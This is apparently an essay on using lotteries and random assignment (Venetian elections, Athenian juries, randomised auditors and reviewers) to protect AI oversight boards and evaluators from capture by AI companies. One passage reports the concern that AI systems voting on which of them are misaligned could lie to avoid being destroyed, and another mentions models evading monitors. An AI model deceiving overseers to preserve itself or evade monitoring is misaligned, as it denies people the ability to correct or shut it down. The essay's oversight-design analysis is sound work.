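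The theorem doesn't extend exactly to ballots that allow ties, although such a rule still has to take one of Gibbard's forms whenever nobody reports a tie. It also doesn't strictly cover the Venetian procedure, because electors voted afresh in every round instead of submitting one ranking, though the extra opportunities for tactics seem unlikely to have made that procedure safer. A rule fails the test if one voter could gain from voting tactically in even one possible election, so a designer can't use the theorem to work out how often this would happen or how much harm it would do. Carla's supporters voting for Boris, for example, would be a minor problem. Even a strategy-proof rule such as random ballot doesn't stop bribery, because it counts a paid vote exactly like an honest one.

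### Procedures that are hard to calculate

A designer who can't remove the incentive to vote strategically may still be able to make the right strategy hard to find. *Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2012) studies procedures that draw some of the voters by lot and then apply an ordinary voting rule to their ballots. These procedures are modeled on the one used by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which draws ten of about a hundred volunteers to nominate its chair.

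Many of these procedures are "NP-hard" to manipulate, which means that no known method finds the answer quickly in every large case. One example is the Borda count, in which a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival ranked below them. A single voter who knows everyone else's ballot can easily work out how to manipulate an ordinary Borda count. Once a lottery decides which ballots count, the voter has to consider an enormous number of possible groups of voters, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Walsh and Xia prove the same for lottery versions of four other well-known rules. Manipulation stays easy to work out when there are few candidates and few manipulators, or when each voter names just one person.

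NP-hardness is weak protection for an AI board, as Walsh and Xia partly acknowledge, because it describes the worst cases, which may be rare. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, Walsh (2010) tested two voting rules that are hard to manipulate in theory, neither of which includes a lottery. The tests covered millions of elections, using random votes, correlated votes and samples of real voting records. In almost every election, a computer could easily find a successful manipulation or prove that none existed.

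The word "easy" can also mislead. With five candidates, Walsh and Xia's general method for calculating a candidate's exact chance counts as fast in theory, but the number of steps grows with the 120th power of the number of voters, so nobody could run it. A manipulator doesn't need an exact answer, though, and could get a good estimate by simulating a few thousand draws. Several of the proofs concern whether a candidate's chance is above zero, which is hard to determine but doesn't matter to a briber if the chance is one in a billion.

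The results also assume that voters fix their ballots before the lottery. Walsh and Xia leave the case of voting after the draw to later work, but expect it to create more opportunities for manipulation. On a real AI board, the electors would almost certainly meet and vote after the draw, when only nine people's preferences matter. Making manipulation hard to compute would also deter an AI company less than almost any other opponent.

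### When the voters are also the candidates

When the specialists in a pool choose a board from among themselves, a voter may put their own seat ahead of the board's quality. The most promising candidate has a reason not to vote for the second most promising. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) gives the example of two people who are tied for the most votes and have voted for each other. Either can change the result by voting for someone else.

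A selection rule is "impartial" if the nominations a person makes cannot affect their own chance of selection. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) summarises what such rules can achieve. It measures a rule by the total nominations its winners receive, as a fraction of the highest total for any group of the same size.

An impartial rule that doesn't use chance and always fills every seat can't guarantee any fixed fraction. Suppose Anna and Boris nominate each other for one seat, and the rule picks Boris. If Anna withdraws her nomination of Boris, impartiality means that she still can't win. The seat must be filled, so Boris wins even though Anna has the only nomination. With a lottery, one of the two has at most a 50 percent chance when they nominate each other. If that person withdraws their nomination of the other, they have the only nomination but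 still at most a 50 percent chance. No impartial rule for a single seat can therefore guarantee more than half.

One rule reaches this limit. It puts everyone in random order and goes down the list, keeping one person as the current leader. For each new person, it counts the nominations from everyone earlier in the list except the current leader. If the new person has more than the leader had, they become the leader, and whoever leads at the end wins. A voter's nominations count only after the voter is out of the running, so they can't affect the voter's own chances.

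A guarantee of one half is weak for choosing a single chair, but it describes only the worst case, and the result improves with more seats. Cembrano and colleagues report that *Sum of Us* (2009) gives a randomised rule whose result gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as the number of seats grows. An expert's prediction of who will be the most popular can also help if everyone nominates exactly one person. The random-order rule can put the predicted person last, where it counts nearly all their nominations. The most popular person then always wins if the prediction is right, and the guarantee is still one half if it is wrong.

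Cembrano and colleagues mention AI alignment proposals in which AI systems would vote on which of them are misaligned, and those systems would then be destroyed. They call it naive to expect honest votes from systems that could save themselves by lying. Impartial rules would remove that particular incentive.

Impartial rules protect a board against vanity and ambition much better than against a faction. Two candidates can still agree to nominate each other, since each one's vote affects the other's chances, and a company's loyalists can still all nominate the same colleague.

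### A nine-seat AI safety board

The seven-round procedure chooses one person, so an authority that wants a nine-member board has to decide how the last college of 45 fills the seats. Suppose the pool again has two hundred specialists, forty of them loyal to the company. If a simple majority of the college elects each member, whichever side has a majority can take all nine seats. Under the assumptions of Mowbray and Gollmann, the forty loyalists would do this about 7 percent of the time. A plain lottery resists a small faction better than the Venetian method does. Drawing the nine members directly from the pool gives the loyalists a majority only 1.7 percent of the time, and even then they would rarely have more than five or six seats.

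Requiring 35 of the 45 approvals for each member, the same proportion as seven out of nine, lowers the loyalists' chance of filling the board alone to 1.7 percent. The authority could do better with an even simpler version, drawing nine electors once and letting them choose the board directly, with seven approvals required for each member. The table shows who would control the choice.

| Procedure | Loyalists choose alone | The two sides must bargain | The others choose alone |
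|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of nine electors, seven approvals | 0.02% | 26% | 74% |
| Seven rounds, 35 of 45 approvals | 1.7% | 14% | 85% |
| Seven rounds, simple majority at the end | 7% | 0% | 93% |

When the final vote requires a supermajority, extra rounds mostly replace bargains with outright victories for one side or the other. This is also true when the company's side is the larger one. With 60 percent of a large pool, it would choose the whole board alone about 23 percent of the time with one draw and about 44 percent with seven rounds. One draw followed by a supermajority vote therefore seems better for an AI board, provided that the electors can bargain without conceding too much.

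The authority still has to decide what happens if the bargaining fails. If the default is no board, a company that prefers that outcome can tell its three electors to hold out forever. A better default would be to draw the unfilled seats by lot from the pool. The loyalists would then expect about a fifth of those seats, which limits what they can demand.

Fewer rounds also leave more candidates eligible if the rules bar electors from the board. Such a bar is the simplest way to make the choice impartial. In the seven-round version, up to 144 of the two hundred candidates could serve in a college, leaving as few as 56 to choose from, compared with 191 after a single draw.

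### More factions, bribes and competence

The assumption of two solid factions may not hold, because critics of an AI company might agree on little except their distrust of it. Mowbray and Gollmann give an extreme example in which one candidate has 239 firm supporters, while the other 241 voters each want to be doge and rank that candidate last. The candidate would still win more than half the time under the Doge procedure, because the 241 don't combine their votes even when they have enough to control a college. Independent members of an AI pool could have the same problem if academics, consumer groups and former regulators each insisted on their own nominee, and the company's people could benefit from this without having a majority.

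With many candidates and no fixed factions, the procedure seems to favour broadly acceptable people. Mowbray and Gollmann gave each of 480 simulated voters a random list of ten favourites and assumed that electors choose people with tastes like their own. They ran the election 10,000 times with the same lists, then repeated the experiment with two more sets of lists. Each time, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 of the elections, although initial support differed only slightly between candidates. Increasing the number of rounds from six to eight helped the leading candidates considerably, and further rounds made little difference. This supports adding a few rounds if a pool has no organised factions, but real preferences are not random, and a pool for an AI oversight body would probably have at least one faction.

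A more serious omission is bribery between rounds. The models fix everyone's loyalty at the start, but a real company could wait until it knew who the first nine electors were. If two of them were already on its side, it would need to buy five more. The captured nine could then put all forty loyalists into the first college of 45, and despite the later lotteries, the company would win a majority in the last college about 99 percent of the time. Extra rounds also give a briber more chances to find a weak group.

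Medieval cities relied on safeguards outside the voting rule to prevent manipulation. According to Uckelman and Uckelman, electors in twelfth-century Pistoia swore to accept no bribes and make no deals, and Bologna and Siena required the vote to follow immediately after the choice of electors. An AI authority that confines its electors, as Venice did, can also hold the vote immediately if it has the candidates' files ready before the draw.

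The models also leave out competence, which is the main reason to have electors vote, so they treat a competent board and an incompetent one as equal if the same faction chose them. In the earlier example, a straight draw had a 4 percent chance of leaving the board without anyone who had helped build one of the most advanced AI models, while electors who valued that experience could give as many seats as they liked to people who had it. But nine specialists drawn by lot might choose the most famous people in the field, many of whom are funded by companies. Before relying on the method, an authority could test it by drawing several groups of electors, asking each to choose a practice board from the same files, and checking whether the groups agree and can explain their choices.

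## Drawing judges on the day in the Athenian courts

Bologna and Siena made their electors vote soon after the draw so that nobody had time to influence them. Athenian courts were based on the same idea some fifteen hundred years earlier. In the later fourth century BC, a man hoping to sit on a jury left home in the morning without knowing whether he would serve, in which courtroom or on what case. If chosen, he had voted and collected his pay by evening.

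### A juror's morning

The fullest account is in *The Athenian Constitution*, written in about 330 BC by Aristotle or possibly one of his students. Each year the city drew 6,000 potential jurors by lot, probably from volunteers (Lanni, *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, 2026). They had to be male citizens over thirty who owed the state nothing and still had their civil rights. Each had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his home district (deme) and a letter from alpha to kappa. The letters divided the jurors of each of the city's ten tribes into ten sections of about equal size.

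The courts sat on roughly 200 days a year and needed between 1,500 and 2,000 jurors each time. Members of the pool could turn up whenever they liked. Those who did went through these steps:

1. They entered by tribe and dropped their tickets into ten chests, one for each letter. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and the man it belonged to became the "ticket-hanger" for his section. He put his section's tickets into one column of slots on an allotment machine, the *kleroterion*. Aristotle explains that a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.
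2. Each tribe had two machines with five columns each, so a full row held five tickets with five different letters. The magistrate drew a black or white die for each row. White meant that all five men served, and black meant that all five went home. He therefore had no chance to pick out individuals.
3. Each man chosen drew a counter with the letter of a court on it and showed it to the magistrate, who dropped his ticket into that court's chest. This stopped jurors from choosing their own court, and stopped anyone else from collecting friendly jurors in one place.
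4. An attendant gave him a staff in the colour painted over his court's door. If he tried to enter a different court, the staff gave him away. His ticket also went to the court he had drawn, where officials used it to call him up for his pay.
5. Once the courts were full, another draw matched the presiding magistrates to the courtrooms. According to Aristotle, this kept them from knowing in advance which court they would have.
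6. Each magistrate then drew five of his jurors to run the proceedings. One looked after the water-clock that limited the speeches, and four counted the votes. A litigant couldn't corrupt the timekeeper or the counters beforehand, because until then nobody held those jobs.

### Why the hour of the draw mattered

Athens assigned jurors by lot long before it adopted this procedure, but the lots alone gave much weaker protection. MacDowell, in *Studies on Greek Law, Oratory and Comedy*, distinguishes three arrangements. Until at least 422 BC, a lottery assigned each juror to one court for the whole year. A litigant knew which magistrate's court would hear his case, so he could identify the jurors and approach them well before the trial. By about 393, jurors received only a letter for the year, and a draw each morning sent whole lettered panels to the courts. By the middle of the fourth century,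 the morning draw assigned jurors individually. Under both later arrangements, litigants could not know which jurors would hear their case until the day of the trial.

MacDowell suggests that bribers found a way around the second arrangement. The Greek verb for bribing a jury, *dekazein*, seems to come from the word for ten, and an ancient commentator describes corrupt jurors meeting in tens. There were probably ten lettered panels, so a litigant could recruit groups of ten men, one from each panel, knowing that one member of every group would be on his jury. He would give each group's leader a single bribe to pass on to the man who served, if that man voted in the litigant's favor. MacDowell admits that he has no direct evidence for this.

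Whether or not the Athenians used this scheme, it shows a weakness in the earlier estimate that a company would have to bribe 150 of two hundred specialists to be fairly sure of controlling a nine-member board. The estimate gives the number of people who must agree to a bribe, but a company that pays only those who are drawn never has to pay more than nine. It still needs 150 people to agree in advance, so the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of keeping a secret among them.

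In 388 BC a prosecutor claimed that two men accused of embezzlement had boasted of bribing more than 2,100 potential jurors. Papakonstantinou (2012), in *Jurors (dikastai) in Athenian Judiciary Binding Curses*, allows that this may be rhetorical exaggeration. If the boast were true, a fair draw from the 6,000 would put about 175 bribed men on a jury of 501. A majority would require another 76 votes, which a defendant with a reasonable case could well get from the other 326 jurors. This fits Papakonstantinou's view that bribers probably concentrated on prominent trials in which public opinion was already divided.

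After the draw, a briber had very little time. Lanni puts the length of a private trial at between half an hour and a few hours. Public trials took all day, with about 396 minutes for speeches by MacDowell's calculation, but ended before evening. People still used the short gap between the draw and the start of the trial to approach jurors. Demosthenes opened one prosecution by reminding the jurors of the men who had pestered them during the draw.

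Secret voting and large juries made these last-minute approaches less useful. A briber who can't see how anyone votes can still promise to pay every juror if the verdict goes his way. But on a jury of 501, a single vote decides the case less than 4 percent of the time, even if each of the other 500 jurors is equally likely to vote either way, so a juror can accept the promise and vote as he pleases with little effect on whether he is paid. On a nine-member board, one vote would be decisive 27 percent of the time under the same assumption, so members would have a much stronger reason to vote as the briber wants. A small AI oversight board can copy the Athenian timetable and secret ballot, but it would still be easier to bribe than an Athenian jury.

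### Was bribery really the reason?

The best evidence that the procedure was meant to prevent corruption is that Aristotle repeatedly says so. Conover (2014), in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, counts at least four places where Aristotle presents a step in the procedure as a precaution against corrupting the jury. Aristotle also reports that the city moved the draw for some other offices from the demes to the larger tribes because the demes had been selling the posts.

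Anytus, a general who later became one of the accusers of Socrates, went on trial in about 409 BC for losing the outpost of Pylos. According to *The Athenian Constitution*, he escaped conviction by bribing the jury and was the first to do so. The work dates from about eighty years after the trial, so it may repeat a hostile tradition. Papakonstantinou thinks the case may have helped bring about the switch from yearly to daily assignment, but MacDowell thinks the daily draw of panels must already have existed, because the text uses the "tenning" verb for what Anytus did. If MacDowell is right, Anytus managed to bribe a jury that was drawn on the morning of his trial.

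The laws are also good evidence that Athenians worried about bribery in the courts, but not that it was common. Both giving and taking a bribe in court carried the death penalty, and a separate procedure dealt with people who had used bribery to win acquittal in a citizenship trial. But Conover knows of no recorded prosecution under the laws against bribing juries.

Some of the changes may have been directed against cheating jurors as much as against rich litigants. Jurors received three obols (half a drachma) only on days when they served, and a comedy of 388 BC refers to men with "many letters". Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, takes this to mean that some jurors had acquired several tickets, which gave them a better chance of a day's pay or of a case in which somebody was offering bribes. He thinks this abuse prompted the city to move the allotment machines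 from local centres to the marketplace, where each man had to enter the draw with his proper section.

### Spare layers and surviving machines

Carawan also remarks that the successive layers of chance seem redundant. If the dice are fair and the counters well mixed, nobody can predict who will sit where, so the section letters and the draw for the magistrates don't make the jury any less predictable.

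The layers matter more if one of them fails, because the draw for courts undoes most of what a dishonest ticket-hanger could achieve. Suppose five friends with different section letters persuade their ticket-hangers to put their tickets in the same row. The dice will then take all five or none. If they are chosen, each man still has to draw a counter for his court, and with four courts of equal size, all five will land in the same one only about once in 250 times.

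The section letters are harder to explain as a protection against bribery. Carawan suggests that they were meant to balance the regions of Attica, the territory around Athens, so that each row of five included men from every part of a tribe's land. The classicist Victor Bers emphasises the ritual and thinks it reassured people who were not on the jury. Conover replies that the ritual also mattered to the jurors, because the staffs and the procession to the courts reminded them that they were no longer acting as private citizens. These explanations are compatible with a fear of bribery, but they mean that a modern designer shouldn't assume every step was there for security.

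Archaeologists have found pieces of many allotment machines in Athens. The machines were marble slabs with slots for the tickets and a funnel at the side for the dice. The pieces helped the historian Sterling Dow work out in the 1930s how the draw operated. Before that, translators of Aristotle wrote of "rooms" for drawing lots where scholars now read "machines".

Most of the surviving machines are too late to confirm the details of Aristotle's account. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, publishes a fragment naming the treasurer in charge of court fees, which ties it to the courts, but he dates it to the 160s BC, more than a century and a half after the procedure Aristotle describes. Another machine had 300 slots in six columns instead of five, and scholars think the Council used it when Athens had twelve tribes. The stones show that a fast public draw of this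 kind was practical, but not how the courts of the 330s arranged their machines or whether anyone cheated.

### Checks on other offices, and the jobs Athens didn't draw

Athens chose most of its magistrates by lot too, but they served for longer than a day and needed other safeguards. A man chosen by lot had to pass a scrutiny, the *dokimasia*, before taking office. Cuniberti (2014) discusses Polyeuctus, a prospective member of the Council, whose opponent argued at the scrutiny that his corruption disqualified him.

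Nearly all terms of office lasted one year, and some were much shorter. According to Aristotle, the man who presided over the Council's standing committee held the keys to the state's treasuries and records for only a night and a day, and could never hold the post again. As with the juries, anyone who wanted to bribe him had little time to do so.

At the end of his term, every official faced an audit, the *euthyna*, at which any citizen could accuse him of taking bribes. The penalty was a fine of ten times the bribe, or death. These audits may not have been very thorough. Conover notes that the city apparently allowed only three days for 1,200 officials, and finds records of just seventeen audit cases in the whole history of the democracy, seven of them about bribery. Jurors faced no audit, which left them free to offend powerful people, though spectators sometimes berated them on their way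 out.

The Athenians elected some officials instead of choosing them by lot. These included military officers and, according to Aristotle, the military treasurer, the managers of the festival fund and the superintendent of springs. Conover adds ambassadors and says these officials were elected because their jobs required special skill.

The Athenians did not count judging among the skilled jobs, and they tried to keep it that way. Fleck and Hanssen (2011) point out that Athens banned professional legal experts. Experts make it possible to write and enforce detailed laws, but they can also use their knowledge to twist decisions for their own benefit. An AI oversight body can't ban experts, because it needs people who understand the model.

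### A panel drawn just before a release

An AI authority could still use a similar timetable. It could draw nine members from its pool of two hundred on a Monday morning, bring them to a closed building that afternoon and keep them there until they vote on Friday. The company would learn their names only when the hearing began, and could speak to them only in the hearing room. The authority should announce the decision without the vote count, because a unanimous result from nine people reveals how everyone voted.

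If people can decline to serve, a late draw can favour the company, just as a call for volunteers can. Suppose all forty of the company's loyalists keep the week free, but only half of the other 160 specialists can come at short notice. The loyalists are then a third of those available, and their chance of a majority rises from 1.7 percent to about 14 percent. To prevent this, the authority could fix hearing dates months ahead, pay the whole pool to keep them free and require anyone drawn to attend.

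The bigger difficulty is that gathering the evidence may take weeks. Athenian jurors could decide an embezzlement case after a day of speeches, but nobody can find out in five days whether a company's monitors would catch a model trying to evade them. Transluce planned six weeks for its review at OpenAI, and Apollo planned four months. Few good specialists would agree to be shut away for that long.

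The authority could instead separate the investigation from the decision. Evaluators would spend the weeks they need inside the company and write a report, and the panel would be drawn only once the report was ready. This protects the panel but makes the evaluators a more attractive target, since the company would know who they were throughout the investigation and the panel would depend on their work. Choosing the evaluators by lot as well would help a little.

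Athens partly dealt with this dependence by having two opposing sides argue before the jury, with a water-clock limiting how long each could speak. A release hearing would similarly need someone whose job is to argue against release, with the same access to the evidence as the company's staff. Otherwise, the panel might spend most of its week listening to the company.

Drawing lots at the last moment, as the Athenians did to choose vote counters, would also be a good way to choose the members who write up a panel's findings. A faction could still get most of the drafting places by luck, but the company would have no time to try to influence the drafters specifically.

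If the panel decides it needs more evidence, the authority must either recall the same nine people a month later or draw nine new ones. Recalling them gives the company a month to approach members whose names it knows. A new draw prevents this but, like a resubmission, gives the company another chance at a friendly panel. The new draw is probably safer if the company has few allies in the pool, but recalling the original nine may be better if allies make up as much as 40 percent of it.

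## Assigning auditors, reviewers and red teams by lot

A panel that relies on an evaluator's report can't be much more independent than the evaluator. If the company hired the evaluator and can hire a different one next time, a harsh report is expensive. Suppose an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of the next contract after a lenient report and a 30 percent chance after a harsh one, and the contract is worth $2 million to it. A harsh report then costs it $1 million on average, even if the company never complains. More generally, the cost is

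$$(r_L - r_H)\,V + (F_L - F_H)$$

Here $r_L$ and $r_H$ are the evaluator's chances of getting the next contract after a lenient and a harsh report, $V$ is the value of that contract, and $F_L$ and $F_H$ are what the company pays for the current report in each case.

If an outside authority draws the evaluator by lot, $r_L$ equals $r_H$ and the first part disappears. The second part remains unless someone other than the company controls the fee. The first part can return if, for example, the company may hire the evaluator for other work or has a say in who stays on the authority's list. So random assignment removes the incentive to be lenient only if the company has no control over the evaluator's income or the list.

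### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists have tested a reform of this kind on factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and many hire a private firm to do it. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the plant's emissions and send the results to the state regulator. The rules included some safeguards, such as requiring audit teams to requalify every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants could still shop around, and they and the auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

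In the experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe, the regulator let the researchers change the system for two years. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, 240 carried on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, came under new rules:

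- A lottery matched auditors with plants, and each plant had to use the auditor it drew.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
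- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73 percent of their particle readings fell in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

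The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant assigned to it by lottery. So the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because there are too few evaluators to exclude many of them.

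Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the plants furthest over the limit. The share of readings within the law hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so it makes sense that honest audits changed the behavior of the plants most likely to be punished.

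But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the lottery, because every plant under the new rules got all of the changes. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments had a separate effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the payments began. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise the timing.

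They argue that each part depends on the others. With back-checks but no lottery, auditors who wanted more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A lottery without a proper fee might assign a plant an auditor who couldn't afford to take the measurements. With higher pay but no back-checks, a plant could still secretly pay the auditor. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test any of these partial versions.

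Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the research network that worked with the regulator, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now matches auditors with plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and the plants pay a fixed fee. India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, also call for "a random assignment method". But they leave audit fees to later guidelines, and another clause lists audits assigned by the "project proponent", the business under audit. If businesses can choose their auditors for some of these audits, the auditors again have a reason to please them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues more broadly that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors'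 credibility.

### Italian towns and their auditors

Italy has come closer to testing the effect of a lottery alone. Every Italian town has one or three outside auditors, who check and advise on its budget for a three-year term. Mayors in effect chose them until 2011, when the national government introduced a lottery during a debt crisis. Local offices of the Interior Ministry now draw three names from a regional list for each post, and the first person drawn takes the job unless they refuse or have a conflict of interest. National limits on the auditors' pay stayed the same. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, so researchers can compare towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

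In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that when auditors were drawn by lot, the share who got a second term in the same town fell from 57 percent to 1 percent, and the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to less than 1 percent. Towns with a drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. They did this by collecting over 20 percent more property tax, apparently from owners whom mayors had previously not pursued.

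Under the old system, auditors could serve two terms, so those in their second had no reappointment to lose. The lottery made a bigger difference in towns where the last auditor under the old system had been in a first term, as we would expect if fear of losing the job had made auditors lenient. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive. The reform also changed who the auditors were, because almost 14,000 new people joined the list and made up about 60 percent of it. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw picked a newcomer. Larger towns had to draw from experienced auditors and still improved, so new people can't be the whole explanation.

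Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They think the auditors drawn by lot stopped towns from making their finances look better than they were. In central and southern Italy, the first digits in the accounts also moved closer to the pattern that unmanipulated figures tend to follow (Benford's law), which supports this explanation.

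Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. The two studies define a surplus differently. Barone and colleagues' data include surpluses per resident from about minus 21,000 to plus 52,000 euros, whereas Vannutelli capped extreme values. Barone and colleagues also used for comparison towns in Italy's autonomous regions, which Vannutelli excluded because those regions set their own budget rules. Vannutelli's handling of extreme values and choice of comparison towns seem safer, but they don't resolve the disagreement. Both papers conclude that drawn auditors were tougher, one because the accounts got better and the other because they got worse, so neither result could easily have counted against the lottery.

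AI oversight would have the same problem. If reported dangers rose after a switch to evaluators drawn by lot, the evaluators might have become more honest or the models more dangerous. In Gujarat, repeat measurements by engineers made it possible to tell such explanations apart.

Italy's large towns opposed the lottery, and in December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, they won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

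### A lottery for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the issuer of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. After many highly rated mortgage securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed taking that choice away from issuers of structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans. The Senate passed the plan in May 2010, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and then adopt it unless an alternative would serve investors better.

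The SEC's request for comments in the Federal Register (2011) explains how the plan would have worked. An issuer would apply to a new board with a majority of investor representatives, and the board could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. The board would choose from a list of qualified agencies, perhaps by lottery or rotation, and could send more work to agencies that had performed well. An agency could turn down a job if it explained why in writing. Once an issuer had its assigned rating, it could buy others from any agency.

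This last provision was probably the biggest weakness, because an agency that hoped to sell the second rating still had a reason to go easy on the first. In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff worried that issuers would go on shopping for ratings in this way and that some agencies might not apply to join the list. DBRS, one of the smaller agencies, told the SEC that central assignment was neither necessary nor appropriate, even though a lottery might have brought it a lot of business.

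The market was also very concentrated. Eight agencies had registered to rate these products, but the largest three had produced about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings. A lottery with equal chances would have given the other five agencies five eighths of the new work, and they might not have had the staff to do it, since they had produced only about 6 percent of the existing ratings. If the board had weighted the draw by capacity instead, most of the work would have gone to the same three agencies.

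Sending more work to accurate agencies also requires a way to measure accuracy, and the SEC pointed out that defaults can be very rare. An agency could be badly wrong about the risk for years before anyone noticed. AI evaluators would have much the same problem when they judge the chance of a catastrophe, although another team can repeat their individual tests.

According to the law firm Orrick, the staff study compared the lottery with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable as the next step. One alternative was to build on an existing SEC rule that requires an issuer to give the agencies it didn't hire the same information it gives the one it hired, so that they can publish their own ratings. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before any decision. The SEC held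 the roundtable in 2013, and the new rules for rating agencies that it adopted the following year did not include an assignment system.

### How litigants get the judge they want

Courts have far more experience with random assignment, and lawyers have had time to find its weak points. The easiest to exploit is a pool with only one judge. Many US federal courts are split into divisions, and Bloomberg Law's *Judge shopping will only get easier without rule changes* explains that a rural division may have only one or two judges, who get every case filed there. A 2018 study it cites counted at least 81 such divisions.

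Patent owners who filed in the Western District of Texas could be nearly certain that one judge, Alan Albright, would hear their cases. *Do judicial assignments matter?* finds that filings fell significantly after the court began assigning these cases at random, which suggests that many patent owners had filed there to get Albright.

Lawyers can also undermine random assignment by choosing when to file. In US consumer bankruptcies, courts assign each case to a trustee, typically a private lawyer who audits the debtor's finances and looks for hidden assets. Trustees probably resemble AI evaluators more closely than judges do. *Manipulating Random Assignment* finds that random assignment of trustees is failing in Chicago and parts of New York, though not in Los Angeles. Trustees in the same court get noticeably different kinds of cases, and the evidence points to attorneys timing their filings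 strategically. If a court drew only from the trustees on duty that week, a lawyer with a copy of the rota could wait to file until a lenient group was on duty.

The assignment of judges in corporate bankruptcies is predictable too. Kristoph Kleiner of the Kelley School of Business studied filings from 2010 to 2020 and concluded that sophisticated lawyers and investors routinely exploit this. Earlier research had suggested that assignment was random. Only one US bankruptcy court told researchers that it did not assign cases randomly, and other studies found that a debtor's characteristics didn't predict its judge, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2022). A court's own report is therefore not enough to establish that assignment is random, and neither is a check on averages, which would hardly change if a few well-advised companies were choosing their judges while all the others were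 assigned theirs at random.

Officials can also interfere after the draw. HotNews, a Romanian news site, describes two methods in Romania, where the courts adopted random allocation to reduce corruption. Senior judges moved files to other judges without clear legal rules, or somebody kept replacing the members of a panel until the desired judge and the file met. In a survey of Romanian magistrates, 50.1 percent of the prosecutors and 44.8 percent of the judges thought that people could influence the system or that it was flawed. (Opinions don't show how often it happened, but these people work in the courts.)

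### Capping the odds in peer review

Courts usually treat their judges as interchangeable, but scientific conferences can't do that with reviewers, because a specialist in computer vision may be no use on a paper about cryptography. A large computer science conference therefore scores every pairing of reviewer and paper, using the reviewer's past publications and "bids" in which reviewers say what they would like to read. A program then finds the assignment with the highest total score. Because the result is predictable, two authors who want to approve each other's papers can bid for them and will quite likely get them.

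*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to add chance without ignoring expertise. The program chooses probabilities instead of a fixed assignment. If $s_{pr}$ is the score for giving paper $p$ to reviewer $r$, and $x_{pr}$ is the probability of that pairing, the program maximises the expected total score

$$\sum_{p,r} s_{pr}\,x_{pr}$$

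subject to three conditions:

$$\sum_r x_{pr} = k, \qquad \sum_p x_{pr} \le m, \qquad 0 \le x_{pr} \le q$$

Every paper gets $k$ reviewers, no reviewer gets more than $m$ papers, and no pairing has a probability above the cap $q$. Choosing probabilities within these limits is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. A lottery then draws a complete assignment so that each pairing occurs with exactly its chosen probability. This is always possible because any table of probabilities within these limits is provably a mixture of complete assignments.

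If the assignment program caps a reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper at one half, a dishonest reviewer gets a friend's paper at most half the time, however they bid. A lower cap gives more protection but makes the program use worse matches more often. The cap works without anyone identifying the dishonest reviewers, which suits a conference with thousands of reviewers who don't know each other.

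But the cap applies to individuals, so a large enough group can get around it. Suppose each paper has three reviewers and the cap is 50 percent. If six colluders all score highest for the same paper, each can have a 50 percent chance of being assigned to it. That averages three colluders per draw, so the group could fill all three places every time. A conference that suspects people from one university, or an AI authority that suspects evaluators who share a funder, needs a separate cap on the group.

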